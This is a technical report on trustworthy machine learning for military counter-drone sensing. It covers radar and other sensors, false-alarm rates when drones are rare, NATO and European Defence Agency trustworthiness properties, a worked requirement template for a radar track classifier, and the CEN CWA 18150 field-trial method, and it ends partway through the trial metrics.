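# Trustworthy Machine Learning for Military Counter-Drone Sensing: Requirements and How to Verify Them

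## How counter-drone sensing works and what machine learning does in it

A counter-drone system detects, tracks and identifies uncrewed aircraft and, where its operators have the authority, stops them. Official texts call these systems C-UAS, short for counter-uncrewed aircraft systems. Armed forces set them up around bases and other sites that drones might watch or attack. Airports and police forces also use them, and much of the public evidence on how well they work comes from civil settings. Small aircraft cause the most difficulty. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on drones below 50 kg, which range from toys of under 200 grams to military fixed-wing aircraft. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the review, and several of its authors work for the radar maker Thales.

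The sensors in a counter-drone system pick up many things besides drones, and machine learning is one way to tell them apart. Engineers train a model on labelled recordings, and the model uses the patterns it has learned to label new signals. The ML component is the trained model together with the processing directly before and after it. An attack may go unnoticed if the component labels the drone as a bird, and someone may fire at the wrong object if it labels a bird or a friendly aircraft as a hostile drone. People who rely on the component therefore need to know what it must do, under which conditions, and what evidence would show that it does.

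### One drone, from first echo to decision

Suppose a quadcopter of about 3.5 kg flies towards a base at 15 metres per second, and a radar covers the approach. The radar transmits radio waves, which echo off the drone and everything else in range. Detection software divides the space into resolution cells, each covering a small span of distance, direction and usually speed, and reports the cells whose echo stands out. A tracker then links the reports from successive updates into a track, a series of detections that the system attributes to one moving object. Next, a classifier assigns the track to a category, at its simplest "drone" or "not a drone".

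Identification goes further by determining which model of drone it is, what it carries and, for an armed force, whose it is. Larger aircraft can signal whose they are by transponder, but small drones often carry none, for reasons of size, weight, cost or intent (Rawat, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Review of Recent Trends in Sensing Methodologies and AI Techniques*). The system must then identify them from sensor signals alone, and a mistake can lead to friendly fire.

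Each step depends on the one before it. A classifier cannot label a drone that the tracker never picked up, and if the tracker briefly loses a drone and picks it up again as a new track, classification starts over. Delays also reduce the time left to react. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that a drone flying at 15 metres per second leaves two minutes to react if the radar classifies it 1.8 km away, and four minutes at 3.6 km. In their own trials, the experimental classifier took about nine seconds on average to identify a tracked object as a drone. A quadcopter at that speed would travel nearly 140 metres in that time.

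*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), the overview paper of a European project called COURAGEOUS, places countermeasures after the detection and identification of a threat. The sensing system provides a track with a label and, in many designs, a confidence score. A commander or operator then decides whether to engage, considering whether the aircraft is hostile, whether the unit may act and who might be underneath. A sensor can establish that a drone is nearby without revealing why it is there, as Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* notes about radio sensing.

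In practice, the classifier's label largely determines which tracks a person looks at, because a surveillance radar can form thousands of tracks an hour and nobody can examine them all. A drone labeled "bird" may never reach a person for a decision.

### What each sensor measures and where it fails

The COURAGEOUS researchers collected information on 260 counter-drone systems and found enough detail on 144 to compare them. The table gives the share of systems that use each type of sensor, with the strengths and limits the paper lists.

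| Sensor | Share of 144 systems | What it measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency monitoring | 64% | Radio signals between a drone and its controller | Drones that emit no signal; crowded spectrum in cities |
| Radar | 55% | Echoes of its own radio waves, which give distance and radial speed | Weak echoes from small drones; resemblance to birds; interference |
| Visible-light camera | 47% | Detailed images | Darkness, haze, fog, rain |
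| Thermal camera | 35% | Heat from motors and batteries | Coarser images; heavy rain, dense fog, hot surroundings |
| Acoustic sensor | 10% | Sound of rotors and motors | Range of a few hundred metres at best; wind, traffic, machinery |
| Lidar | 4% | Laser reflections, which give exact position | Fog, rain and snow; short to medium range |
| Simple infrared sensor | 2% | Changes in infrared radiation across a scene | No image, so little use for classification |

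The shares add up to more than 100% because many systems combine sensors. Even so, 53% rely on a single technology, mostly radio monitoring or radar, while 23% use four or more. These figures count products, so they don't show how many of each are in service or how well they perform.

The strength of a radar echo depends on the target's radar cross section, a measure of reflective strength in square metres. It is defined as σ = 4πR² · |Es|² / |Ei|² in the limit of large R, where Ei is the electric field that arrives at the target, Es is the field that the target scatters back and R is the distance to the radar. The factor R² removes the effect of distance, so σ depends on the target's shape and material, the angle from which the radar views it and the wavelength. Very small drones can have cross sections far below 0.01 square metres, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A radar sensitive enough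 to detect them also picks up birds, which fly at similar heights and speeds. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experimental results in which birds and drones also have similar cross sections.

At low altitude, a drone's echo also arrives mixed with ground clutter, the unwanted echoes from terrain, trees, buildings and vehicles. Ahmad and colleagues counted the tracks that one Thales radar formed at six sites in the UK and France, in a 90-degree sector out to 7.5 km. The hourly average ranged from about 6,500 at a national airport to about 11,200 in a mixed urban and semi-rural area. Usually few of these tracks are drones, so the classifier has to reject almost all of them.

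The best single cue for telling a drone from a bird is micro-Doppler, the frequency shifts that a target's moving parts add to its radar echo. A moving object shifts the frequency of the echo in proportion to its speed towards or away from the radar. At 35 GHz, a target approaching at 10 metres per second shifts it by about 2,300 Hz. Parts of a drone's rotor blades move towards the radar relative to its body while others move away, which adds a pattern of lines on either side of the main shift. A bird's wings can also leave a pattern on some radars, but it looks quite different from that of a rotor, which turns up to several thousand times a minute.

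Ahmad and colleagues put the rotor echo at 15 to 20 decibels below the body's, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of its power. The rotor echo also fades quickly with distance, and roof fans and air-conditioning units produce similar patterns. The radar has to sample fast and stay on the target for long enough, which Rawat and colleagues say limits the use of conventional scanning radars for this purpose.

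Radio-frequency monitoring avoids most of these problems because the sensor only receives signals. It examines how a signal is transmitted (frequency, bandwidth, modulation, timing), not its content. A US military task force stresses this distinction in a public guide, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections*. With direction-finding, radio monitoring can also locate the operator. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025) argues that an active link is the easiest thing to detect, but radar can find a drone that has no link, and the paper recommends using both. A system with radio monitoring alone has zero probability of detecting a drone that flies a programmed route in radio silence, however good its classifier. A requirement that leaves such drones out of its stated conditions would hide this limitation.

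Cameras and microphones are mostly used at closer range. Commonly, the radar or radio sensor points a camera at the track so that a person or an image classifier can confirm what the object is.

### What a learned model replaces

A classical radar detector reports an echo from a cell when its strength exceeds a threshold. The usual method, called constant false-alarm rate detection, sets the threshold from the neighbouring cells so that noise alone crosses it at a constant rate. This method is simple and easy to analyse, but it uses only the strength of the echo.

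*Deep learning-based UAV detection in the low altitude clutter background* (Wu, Wang and Peng, 2022) presents a learned alternative for fixed-wing drones. The method first turns the radar echo into an image of how its frequencies change over time. Two encoders then compress the image. One learns to separate clutter features from target features using samples with and without a drone, and the other learns by reconstructing the image from its compressed form. Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, classifies the echo as containing no drone, one or two.

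On real recordings from a 35 GHz radar, with a signal about twice as strong as the noise, the network scored 67.9% and the classical threshold scored 50.7% at a "false-alarm rate" of 1%. The network missed 21% of the drones, and the classical threshold missed 45%. At a rate of 10%, the scores were 90.4% and 83.3%, so the network's lead was larger at the lower rate.

The detection rate that Wu and colleagues report is overall accuracy, which also counts correct answers on samples without a drone. Their false-alarm rate seems to be the number of false alarms divided by the number of samples the model declared to be drones, whereas radar engineers normally divide by the number of opportunities for a false alarm. The training and test samples also came from the same recordings. The experiment is decent evidence that a learned detector can find structure that a threshold on signal strength misses,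 but it doesn't show much about how well the detector would work at a new site or on a new drone.

Learned models also replace hand-made features. An engineer might write rules on speed, height and radar cross section, or feed a few chosen statistics into a simple classifier. A deep network can learn its own features from the whole spectrogram, an image of frequency against time. The gain can be smaller than a learned model's accuracy suggests. In *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a preprint on a system with several sensors, a learned acoustic model reached 98.12% accuracy, but four simple statistics reached 93.25% on the same data. The preprint attributes this to the dataset, whose drone-free sounds came from unrelated collections, so a classifier could score well by telling the collections apart.

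In the older method of identifying drones by their radio signals, software compares each new emission with a library of known signatures. This works for drones in the library but struggles with new or modified ones. RfAI-3, a commercial product described in Military and Aerospace Electronics, creates a new signature for an unfamiliar signal and shows it to the operator with a confidence level. The description relies on the manufacturer's account and gives no measured error rates. A learned classifier does not eliminate the difficulty with new or modified drones, because it depends on which drones were in its training data.

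Newer research has moved towards combining sensors, which is called fusion. Software can merge the sensors' raw data, the features extracted from it or the separate decisions, according to *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025). In one experiment that Rawat and colleagues review, a camera model reached 90.3% accuracy and an acoustic model 89.0%, while a rule that reported a drone whenever either model did reached 92.5%. Such a rule catches more drones, but it also gives a false alarm whenever either model does. More recent designs learn how much weight to give each input, some using transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Most still do not explicitly model how reliable each sensor is at a given moment, according to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026).

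Single-sensor methods are also improving. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.11% accuracy across five drone types, using rotor echoes that reached the radar without a direct line of sight.

### Misses, false alarms and what a test can show

Detection probability is the chance that a system reports a drone that is present, under stated conditions. Testers measure it in different ways. Ahmad and colleagues analysed 25 trial recordings, each with one drone. The average score was 0.98 if a single correct label at any time was enough, and 0.83 if every radar update counted. Both figures leave out any drone that the radar never tracked. The COURAGEOUS method instead measures how long the system had an identified track on the real drone.

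The false-alarm rate is how often the system reports a drone that is not there, and it means nothing without a unit. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulation study, sets its classical detector to a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 per cell. The map has 4,096 by 128 cells, so if the detector ran over all of it, noise alone would cross the threshold about 50 times per map, before later steps reduce the number of detections.

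Accuracy, the most common figure in machine-learning papers, can hide a high rate of false alarms. The classifier that Ahmad and colleagues tested was 97% accurate but still raised 3.4 false alarms an hour, or about 80 a day. Customers sometimes ask for no more than one in several days, which Ahmad and colleagues consider unrealistic for radar alone in complex surroundings.

Verification shows that a component meets its written requirements, while validation shows that those requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real task. A supplier could run a sound test verifying that the classifier just described meets a requirement of 95% accuracy, and the operators might still switch it off within a week because the requirement was wrong.

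A stricter decision threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. A missed drone may reach its target. A false alarm takes up an operator's attention and a camera's time, can close an airport and, if nobody corrects it, can lead to a shot at a bird or a crewed aircraft. Repeated false alarms also reduce trust in true ones.

The right balance depends on the place. If the classifier with 3.4 false alarms an hour caught every drone, it would produce more than 500 false alarms for each real one in a city that sees one hostile drone a week. At a base under attack by ten drones an hour, roughly three in four alarms would be real. The base commander has good reason to accept a lower alarm threshold because a miss can kill people within minutes, though friendly drones in the same airspace limit how low it can go. In the city, where there are bystanders below and nearly every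 track is harmless, it makes more sense to require confirmation from a second sensor before anyone acts, even though some warnings will come later.

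## Trustworthiness properties and how to write them as requirements

A base commander and a city police force want different balances between missed drones and false alarms, so each buyer must specify in writing the balance its system has to achieve. In Europe, no general AI law sets this balance for a military buyer, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. Military use of AI usually involves a formal transfer of risk from the supplier to the user, according to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). An armed force therefore takes on the risk from any weakness that its requirements did not rule out.

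### What the European Defence Agency and NATO ask for

A white paper from the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU member states, lists 45 properties of trustworthy AI, from accuracy and robustness to energy use and national sovereignty. Volunteers from defence companies, universities and defence ministries wrote it as "food for thought", and it does not bind any government.

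The white paper also proposes that the buyer put the relevant properties from the list in the technical specification and assess the risks before the critical design review, while the design can still change. The buyer would then link each risk to one or more properties, which testers would measure in trials and throughout the system's service life. For example, one risk with a counter-drone classifier is that operators may stop responding because most alarms are false. The buyer could link that risk to a limit on false alarms, which testers can count in a trial.

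Finding a metric for each property is harder. The European Defence Agency defines each property in an annex and lists a metric for it, but the metric for autonomy, observability and several others is "None". The annex defines robustness as keeping the intended performance "under any circumstances", which no test could cover. The entry on reliability is more useful because it specifies five measurements: performance on data like the training data, performance on data that differ somewhat, detection of data that differ a lot, the quality of the model's confidence estimates, and resistance to inputs altered by an adversary.

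NATO set out six principles of responsible use in its AI strategy of 2021, and NATO restated them in its revised strategy of 2024:

- Lawfulness: development and use comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use appropriate judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and verification.
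- Reliability: each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within those uses for its entire life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias.

These are a baseline for member states and contain no thresholds. NATO set up a review board to help put them into practice (NATO, 2022).

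The vocabulary also varies between lists. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) groups the qualities found in a literature survey into eight categories. Its "robustness" includes how easily engineers can modify a system to add capabilities, which the European Defence Agency would call maintainability. Two contracts that both require robustness could therefore require different things, so each has to define the word.

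### What a component can satisfy alone

A sensing component can satisfy an item on its own if testers can check that item by feeding the component signals and examining its outputs. Testers can check accuracy, robustness and generalisation (correct outputs on inputs that were absent from training) this way. They can also check most of NATO's reliability principle, once someone has defined the component's use.

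Other items depend on the developer's records. Nobody can trace an output to a model version and a training set unless the developer kept records of both. Bias mitigation also depends partly on these records. NATO is mainly concerned with bias against people, for example by gender or ethnicity, which hardly arises when a radar classifies tracks. The nearest technical equivalent is uneven performance, such as a classifier that recognises quadcopters well but fixed-wing drones badly because its training data contained few fixed-wing examples.

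Governability depends on the whole counter-drone system. A classifier can flag inputs that seem unfamiliar, but engineers have to build the display that shows the warning, a way to switch the classifier off and a way to operate without it. Availability also depends on the whole system. The European Defence Agency calculates it as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A radar that fails every 500 hours and takes five hours to repair is available 99% of the time, however good the classifier is.

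Lawfulness and accountability rest with commanders and states. A commander needs to know the classifier's error rates, among other facts, but they can't show that a particular engagement was lawful. The white paper also warns that designers often use the human as the main form of redundancy. A specification that relies on an operator to correct the classifier's mistakes places a requirement on the operator, and that requirement needs testing too.

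The component includes the processing around the model because testers cannot verify the model separately, as the European Defence Agency points out. If a radar classifier averages its scores over several seconds before it issues a label, testers have to test the averaging too.

### Eight properties that testers can measure

Many of the items belong to the system, its users or the state rather than to the component. The table condenses the rest into eight properties. The first six concern what the component does with its inputs, and the last two concern whether anyone can establish which component produced an output and whether that component is still the approved one.

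| Property | Definition | Metric | Way to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance | Chance that the component labels a tracked drone as a drone | Share of drones with a correct label, by drone type and range | Flights of drones that record their own position |
| Bounded false alarms | Limit on how often the component labels something else as a drone | False alarms per day at a stated number of tracks | Long recordings at the site, with a check of every alarm |
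| Robustness | Keeping the required performance when inputs vary within stated limits | Detection and false alarms in each band of signal strength, weather and clutter | Trials across the bands; recordings with added noise; mathematical analysis of small changes |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right | Gap between the two in each band of confidence | Labelled recordings that the developer has not used |
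| Recognition of unfamiliar inputs | Ability to flag inputs that differ significantly from the training data | Share of unfamiliar objects flagged; number of familiar ones flagged by mistake | Tests with types of object kept out of training |
| Latency | Time from the start of a track to a correct label | Share of drones with a correct label within a stated number of seconds | Time stamps from test flights, on the hardware that will go into service |
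| Traceability | Ability to establish which input, model version and settings produced an output | Share of sampled outputs that an auditor can reproduce | Replay of stored inputs; audit of development records |
| Security of data and updates | Protection of training data, model and updates against unauthorised change | Share of attempted changes that the system blocks | Attempts to install altered files; comparison of hashes |

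A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The European Defence Agency suggests computing a model's hash after training and checking before each run that it still matches. This only works if the reference hash is secure, since an attacker who can replace both the model and the reference hash will pass the check. The check also can't detect bad training data, because a model trained on corrupted recordings still has a valid hash. Developers therefore need to protect and log the data from the time they collect it.

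### Measuring a radar track classifier

Most published results for drone classifiers use the standard metrics of machine learning. Ahmad and colleagues propose measures that matter more to the people who will operate the radar. Four of them cover most of what a buyer needs:

- Correct-label probability is (1/N) · Σ Cₖ. N is the number of radar updates with a track on the drone, and Cₖ is 1 if the classifier labels it a drone at update k and 0 if it doesn't.
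- Declaration probability is the share of tracked drones for which Cₖ is 1 at least once.
- Classification delay is t⁺ − t⁰, the time from the start of a track (t⁰) to the first correct label (t⁺).
- False-alarm rate is F / T, where F is the number of non-drone tracks that trigger an alarm and T is the length of the recording in hours. Dividing F by the total number of tracks and multiplying by 100 gives the rate per 100 tracks.

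The measures can differ widely for the same flight. In an example from the review, a radar that updates every 0.27 seconds follows a drone for five updates, loses it, and then follows it for four more as a new track. The classifier labels the first track correctly after 0.27 seconds and the second after 0.54 seconds. The declaration probability is 100%, but the classifier is right at only five of the nine updates, so the correct-label probability is 56%.

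The average delay can be misleading because it includes only tracks that eventually received a correct label. A classifier that never recognises the difficult drones can therefore have a short average delay. A safer measure is the share of all tracked drones that the classifier labels correctly within a fixed time, because it counts a drone that is never recognised as a failure.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one false alarm. Under the review's definition, they choose how many consecutive false labels a track must receive, and the published results use one, the strictest choice. If testers count only runs of ten while the operator's screen shows an alarm at the first label, they will report fewer false alarms than the operator sees. Testers should count false alarms by the same rule the screen uses to show them, and should apply that rule to detections too.

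Ahmad and colleagues calculate every measure separately for each recording before averaging, so that a bad result at one site remains visible. They also plot the correct-label probability against the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the drone's echo stands out from the background. That probability falls substantially as the ratio falls. A single average over all flights therefore depends heavily on how many took place at close range, where the echo is stronger.

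Even a careful paper can leave the denominator of an error rate unclear. The review reports a "false positive classification probability" of 0.02 and 3.4 false alarms an hour. If 0.02 meant 2% of non-drone tracks, there would be more than 250 false alarms an hour at the track volumes in these trials. The mismatch seems to arise because the printed formula adds up the results for all tracks without dividing by the number of tracks. A contract that copied the figure as a 2% limit would be far too lenient.

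### False alarms when drones are rare

Suppose a radar at a quiet site forms 10,000 tracks a day on birds, vehicles and other objects, and two on drones. The classifier detects 95% of drones and wrongly labels 1% of the other tracks, which sounds good. On an average day it produces 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alarms and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

1.9 / (1.9 + 100) ≈ 2%.

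An operator would see about 50 false alarms for every real one. Better detection would hardly help, because even a classifier that caught every drone would produce only 2 real alarms among 102, so the false-positive rate has to come down. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be ten false alarms a day and 16% of alarms would be real. To hold false alarms to two a day, the rate has to be 2 / 10,000, or 0.02%, and even then only about half of the alarms would be real.

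Ten thousand tracks a day is a modest number. Even at the quietest site where Ahmad and colleagues counted tracks, the radar formed that many in about an hour and a half. Keeping to two false alarms a day would require a rate of about 0.0013% of tracks there and 0.0007% at the busiest site. Their experimental classifier raised false alarms on about 0.03% of tracks, which is close to the 0.02% required at 10,000 tracks a day. At the volumes in their trials, the same rate produced 3.4 false alarms an hour. It's therefore better to write the requirement in false alarms per day and to state the number of tracks per day it assumes.

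False alarms also tend to come in clusters. A flock of migrating birds or a roof fan can produce many in a short time, and a site that averages two a day might have none for six days and fourteen on the seventh. The requirement should therefore limit the number of false alarms on the worst day as well as the daily average.

The rarity of drones also affects how accurate confidence scores are. Suppose developers calibrate a model on test data in which half of the tracks are drones, so that 90% of the tracks with a score of 0.9 are drones, or odds of nine to one. At the quiet site, the starting odds are 2 to 10,000 instead of one to one. If nothing else changes, the odds for the same score fall to 18 to 10,000, so only about 0.2% of those tracks are drones. A calibration requirement therefore has to specify the mix of tracks for which it holds.

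### Why "accuracy of at least 85%" is not a usable requirement

Accuracy is the fraction of labels that are correct. At the quiet site, a classifier that labels every track "not a drone" is right on 10,000 of 10,002 tracks, so its accuracy is 99.98% even though it never detects a drone.

| Classifier at the quiet site | Drones detected per day | False alarms per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
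| Labels everything "not a drone" | 0 | 0 | 99.98% |
| 95% detection, 0.02% false positives | 1.9 | 2 | 99.98% |
| 95% detection, 1% false positives | 1.9 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 100% detection, 15% false positives | 2 | 1,500 | 85.0% |

All four classifiers meet the requirement. The useless first one scores slightly higher than the good second one, with 2 errors a day against 2.1.

A test set with equal numbers of drones and other objects removes this problem, but very different classifiers can get the same score on it. One can reach 85% accuracy by detecting 70% of drones with no false alarms, and another by detecting every drone but mislabelling 30% of the other objects. The second would raise 3,000 false alarms a day at the quiet site. The supplier may also be able to raise the score by choosing which objects go into the test set.

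The European Defence Agency's annex lists accuracy as the metric for "model correctness", but its later entry on data balance notes that accuracy is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other, which is normal in drone surveillance. Ahmad and colleagues make the same criticism of the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. The classifier with 95% detection and 1% false positives has an F1 score of about 0.97 on a balanced test set and 0.04 at the quiet site.

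The 85% figure also doesn't specify whether it is counted per radar update or per whole track, which drones and weather it covers, or how much evidence is enough, so a supplier and a buyer could both test honestly and still disagree about whether the component had passed.

### A requirement template, applied in full

A usable requirement states the operating conditions, what the component shall do, the threshold it shall meet, the method for showing that it meets the threshold, and the confidence with which this must be shown.

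Confidence Z describes the test, not the model's confidence score. A test with 95% confidence would pass a component that falls short of the threshold at most one time in twenty. This can take many flights or days. Ahmad and colleagues had about four hours of recordings, and a component with six false alarms a day, three times the limit in the example, would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms in four hours.

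If the quiet site described earlier were an airbase, engineers would derive the operating conditions from the mission and the site. In this example, the conditions cover rotary-wing and fixed-wing drones weighing 0.9 to 10 kg within 3 km, by day and night, in wind up to 12 metres per second and rain up to 5 mm an hour, with up to 10,000 other tracks a day.

The time limit also follows from the mission. If the unit needs three minutes to respond, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 2,700 metres in that time. If the radar usually starts a track at 3,000 metres, the classifier has 20 seconds to label the drone, the time it takes to fly the first 300 metres. With illustrative thresholds, the requirements for the radar track classifier could be as follows.

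1. Detection and latency. Under the operating conditions, the component shall label at least 95% of tracked drones as drones within 20 seconds of the start of the track, for rotary-wing and fixed-wing drones separately. A drone without a label by then counts as a miss. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence by flying drones that record their own position at the site.
2. False alarms. Under the operating conditions, the component shall raise no more than two false alarms a day on average, shown with 95% confidence by continuous recording at the site, including a period of bird migration. It shall raise no more than ten on any day of the test.
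3. Robustness. In each band of wind, rain and signal-to-noise ratio within the operating conditions, the component shall still label at least 90% of tracked drones within 20 seconds. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence by flights in each band, with noise-added recordings as supporting evidence.
4. Calibration. With the site's mix of tracks, the share of tracks that are drones shall differ from the stated confidence by no more than five percentage points in each band of confidence. Testers shall show this with 95% confidence on labelled recordings that the developer has never had.
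5. Unfamiliar inputs. Under the operating conditions, the component shall flag at least 80% of tracks from types of object absent from its training data, and no more than five familiar tracks a day. Testers shall show both with 95% confidence, using types that the buyer selects and keeps from the developer.
6. Traceability. For at least 99% of outputs under the operating conditions, an auditor shall be able to reproduce the label from the stored input, model version and settings. The auditor shall show this with 95% confidence by replaying a random sample.
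7. Security. In every operating condition, the component shall refuse to start if the model or its settings differ from the approved version. Testers shall attempt to load altered files, and every attempt must fail. This is a pass-or-fail check on a stated list of attacks, so it has no statistical confidence level and gives no assurance about attacks outside the list.

One version of the component, with one decision threshold, has to meet all seven requirements. Otherwise a supplier could show good detection at a sensitive setting and few false alarms at a strict one, and the unit would never have both at once.

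The first requirement measures time from the start of the track, so a component that passes every item could still fail to protect the base if the radar forms its tracks too late. Ahmad and colleagues discuss measuring from when the drone first becomes detectable, but that moment is hard to determine in complex surroundings. The buyer therefore needs a separate requirement on the detector and tracker.

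If the requirements are written early, they can guide the choice of training data and the first laboratory tests as well as the final trial. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the US defence department's office for developmental testing, recommends this kind of shift from testing as a single event to testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life.

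### Where the properties conflict

Chance and colleagues point out that maximising all qualities can create conflicts between them. The clearest conflict here is between detecting drones and avoiding false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alarms at the airbase from 100 a day to two but lowers detection from 95% to 80%. With two drones a day, the base would miss one every two and a half days instead of one every ten. The classifier's developer is not in a position to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

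A second sensor can ease the conflict. If a camera takes 30 seconds to check an alarm, 100 alarms a day would occupy it for only 50 minutes, so the base might accept the looser threshold and use the camera to reject most of the false alarms. At a site with 9,000 tracks an hour, the same 1% rate would produce 90 alarms an hour and occupy the camera for 45 minutes of every hour. The right threshold for the radar classifier therefore depends on the rest of the system, including what happens in fog, when the camera can't check alarms.

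Low latency conflicts with high confidence because a classifier needs time to collect evidence. Ahmad and colleagues compare a neural network that uses about 5.5 seconds of signal for each decision with one that decides at every update, 0.27 seconds apart. A drone at 15 metres per second flies about 80 metres in the longer interval and 4 metres in the shorter. Requiring ten consecutive drone labels before an alarm would suppress many brief errors but add at least 2.4 seconds, and more whenever a weak echo interrupts the run. Any such delay has to fit within the 20-second limit.

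Flags for unfamiliar inputs also take up the operator's time. If the component flagged 1% of ordinary tracks at the airbase as unfamiliar, the operator would have 100 more items a day to check, as many as the false alarms that the strict threshold removed. The fifth requirement therefore limits mistaken flags as well as missed ones.

Traceability can conflict with secrecy. Detailed logs let an auditor reconstruct an error, but they also record which objects the system recognises and which it misses, so an armed force has to restrict who can read them. The independent testers still need access to verify the sixth requirement.

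Finally, frequent updates conflict with thorough verification. The European Defence Agency describes a force that needs to retrain a model overnight because the enemy has camouflaged its missile batteries, and warns that repeating the full qualification could take too long. A counter-drone unit that meets a new type of drone has the same problem. The unit can decide in advance which of the seven requirements testers must recheck after an update, and testers can at least use the hash to confirm that the version in service is the one they checked.

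## The case for judging systems by standard field trials

The airbase requirements for detection, false alarms and robustness depend on trials at the site. Some researchers and military buyers would rely on such trials more than on any other evidence. A commander needs to know whether the whole system will pick out a real drone in time, and a good classifier is little help if the tracker keeps losing the drone. A field trial tests all the parts together. Testers can run the same trial on a learned model and on a set of hand-written rules, so a supplier gains nothing from a newer method unless it works better.

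Buyers also need to compare products, and suppliers' own figures make this difficult. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), notes that data sheets generally don't mention the weather during the manufacturer's tests. In its product survey, only eight manufacturers stated how accurately their systems track a drone's direction. The least accurate of these figures, 5 degrees, allows an error of 87.5 metres at 1 km.

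Police forces and other agencies have run their own trials, but these are expensive and the results are hard to apply elsewhere, according to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*. If every buyer used the same flights, measurements and definitions, one buyer's results would also be useful to others.

### CWA 18150 step by step

The CEN method, CWA 18150, came out of the COURAGEOUS project. It is a workshop agreement, which interested organisations can produce faster than a full standard, and CEN states that it is not an official standard. Seventeen organisations approved it, including police forces, INTERPOL, two military universities and the arms maker Rheinmetall Air Defence. CEN-CENELEC (2024) invited public comments on the draft for 45 days. The method covers detecting, tracking and identifying drones, but not stopping them.

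It starts from ten scenarios that the researchers developed from past drone incidents and consultations with police and other users. The table lists the values for each intruding drone.

| Scenario | Setting | Light and weather | Drone | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Urban | Daylight, sunny | Multirotor, under 4 kg | 0–10 |
| Airport | Suburban | Sunset, rain | Fixed-wing, under 25 kg | 10–30 |
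| Nuclear plant | Rural | Dark, cloudy | Multirotor, under 4 kg | 10–30 |
| Government building | Urban | Sunset, clear | Three multirotors, under 4 kg | 0–10 |
| Stadium | Suburban | Sunset, cloudy | Multirotor, under 4 kg | 0–10 |
| Outdoor concert | Suburban | Sunset, windy | Multirotor, under 25 kg | 0–10 |
| Political rally | Urban | Sunset, clear | Multirotor, under 25 kg | 0–10 |
| International summit | Rural | Daylight, dusty | Fixed-wing, under 25 kg | 10–30 |
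| Land border | Rural | Dark, misty | Multirotor, under 25 kg | 10–30 |
| Maritime border | Rural | Dark, clear | Multirotor, under 4 kg | 10–30 |

The scenarios still leave testers with choices. In the nuclear plant and stadium scenarios, the written description specifies a drone of more than 15 kg, but the list of values specifies one of less than 4 kg. Two testers could follow the same scenario with very different aircraft, and the larger one would probably be easier to detect.

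Each scenario has a list of requirements. "Shall" marks what a system must do, "should" marks what is desirable but open to compromise, and "may" marks an extra. At the land border, for example, a system shall detect drones in the dark and should identify whether a drone is carrying a load. At a government building, it may tell the operator how long a drone has been in the air.

Many of the requirements have no threshold. The number of drones that a system must track at once at the airport is "t.b.d.", and the limit on false positives at the maritime border is blank. For the prison and the nuclear plant, a system must detect all drones "with no missed detections", which no finite number of test flights could prove. Thresholds depend on the site, so it makes sense to leave them to the buyer. A buyer without thresholds can rank products but can't decide whether the best one is good enough.

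A trial then proceeds as follows:

1. Testers mark out a monitored area around the system, inside a larger area where drones may fly. The system must raise an alarm for any drone in the monitored area, and should not raise one for a drone outside it.
2. They write a script for each flight that fixes the drone model, route, altitude, speed and flight mode. In one example, a DJI Matrice 300 flies at an altitude of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second.
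3. They fit every drone with the same model of satellite-positioning logger and synchronise all clocks. The logged positions are the ground truth, the record of where each drone really was. Testers can't use the planned route for this because wind pushes drones off it.
4. They log the weather, visibility, background noise and radio spectrum. CEN also suggests bringing a falconer, so that birds are certain to be present.
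5. They fly the drones while each system records its detections, tracks and identifications in a common file format. Testers treat the system as a black box, which means that they examine its outputs and not its internal processing.
6. They match the outputs to the real drones, calculate the metrics and convert each one into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Buyers can then weight the scores by importance and combine them.

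### The metrics and what they leave open

Most of the detection metrics use four quantities, which the COURAGEOUS researchers measure mainly as lengths of time. True positives (TP) are the time when an identified track followed a real drone, and false negatives (FN) are the time when a drone was present but no identified track followed it. False positives (FP) are the time when the system identified something else as a drone. True negatives (TN) cover the periods when no drone was present and the system reported none.

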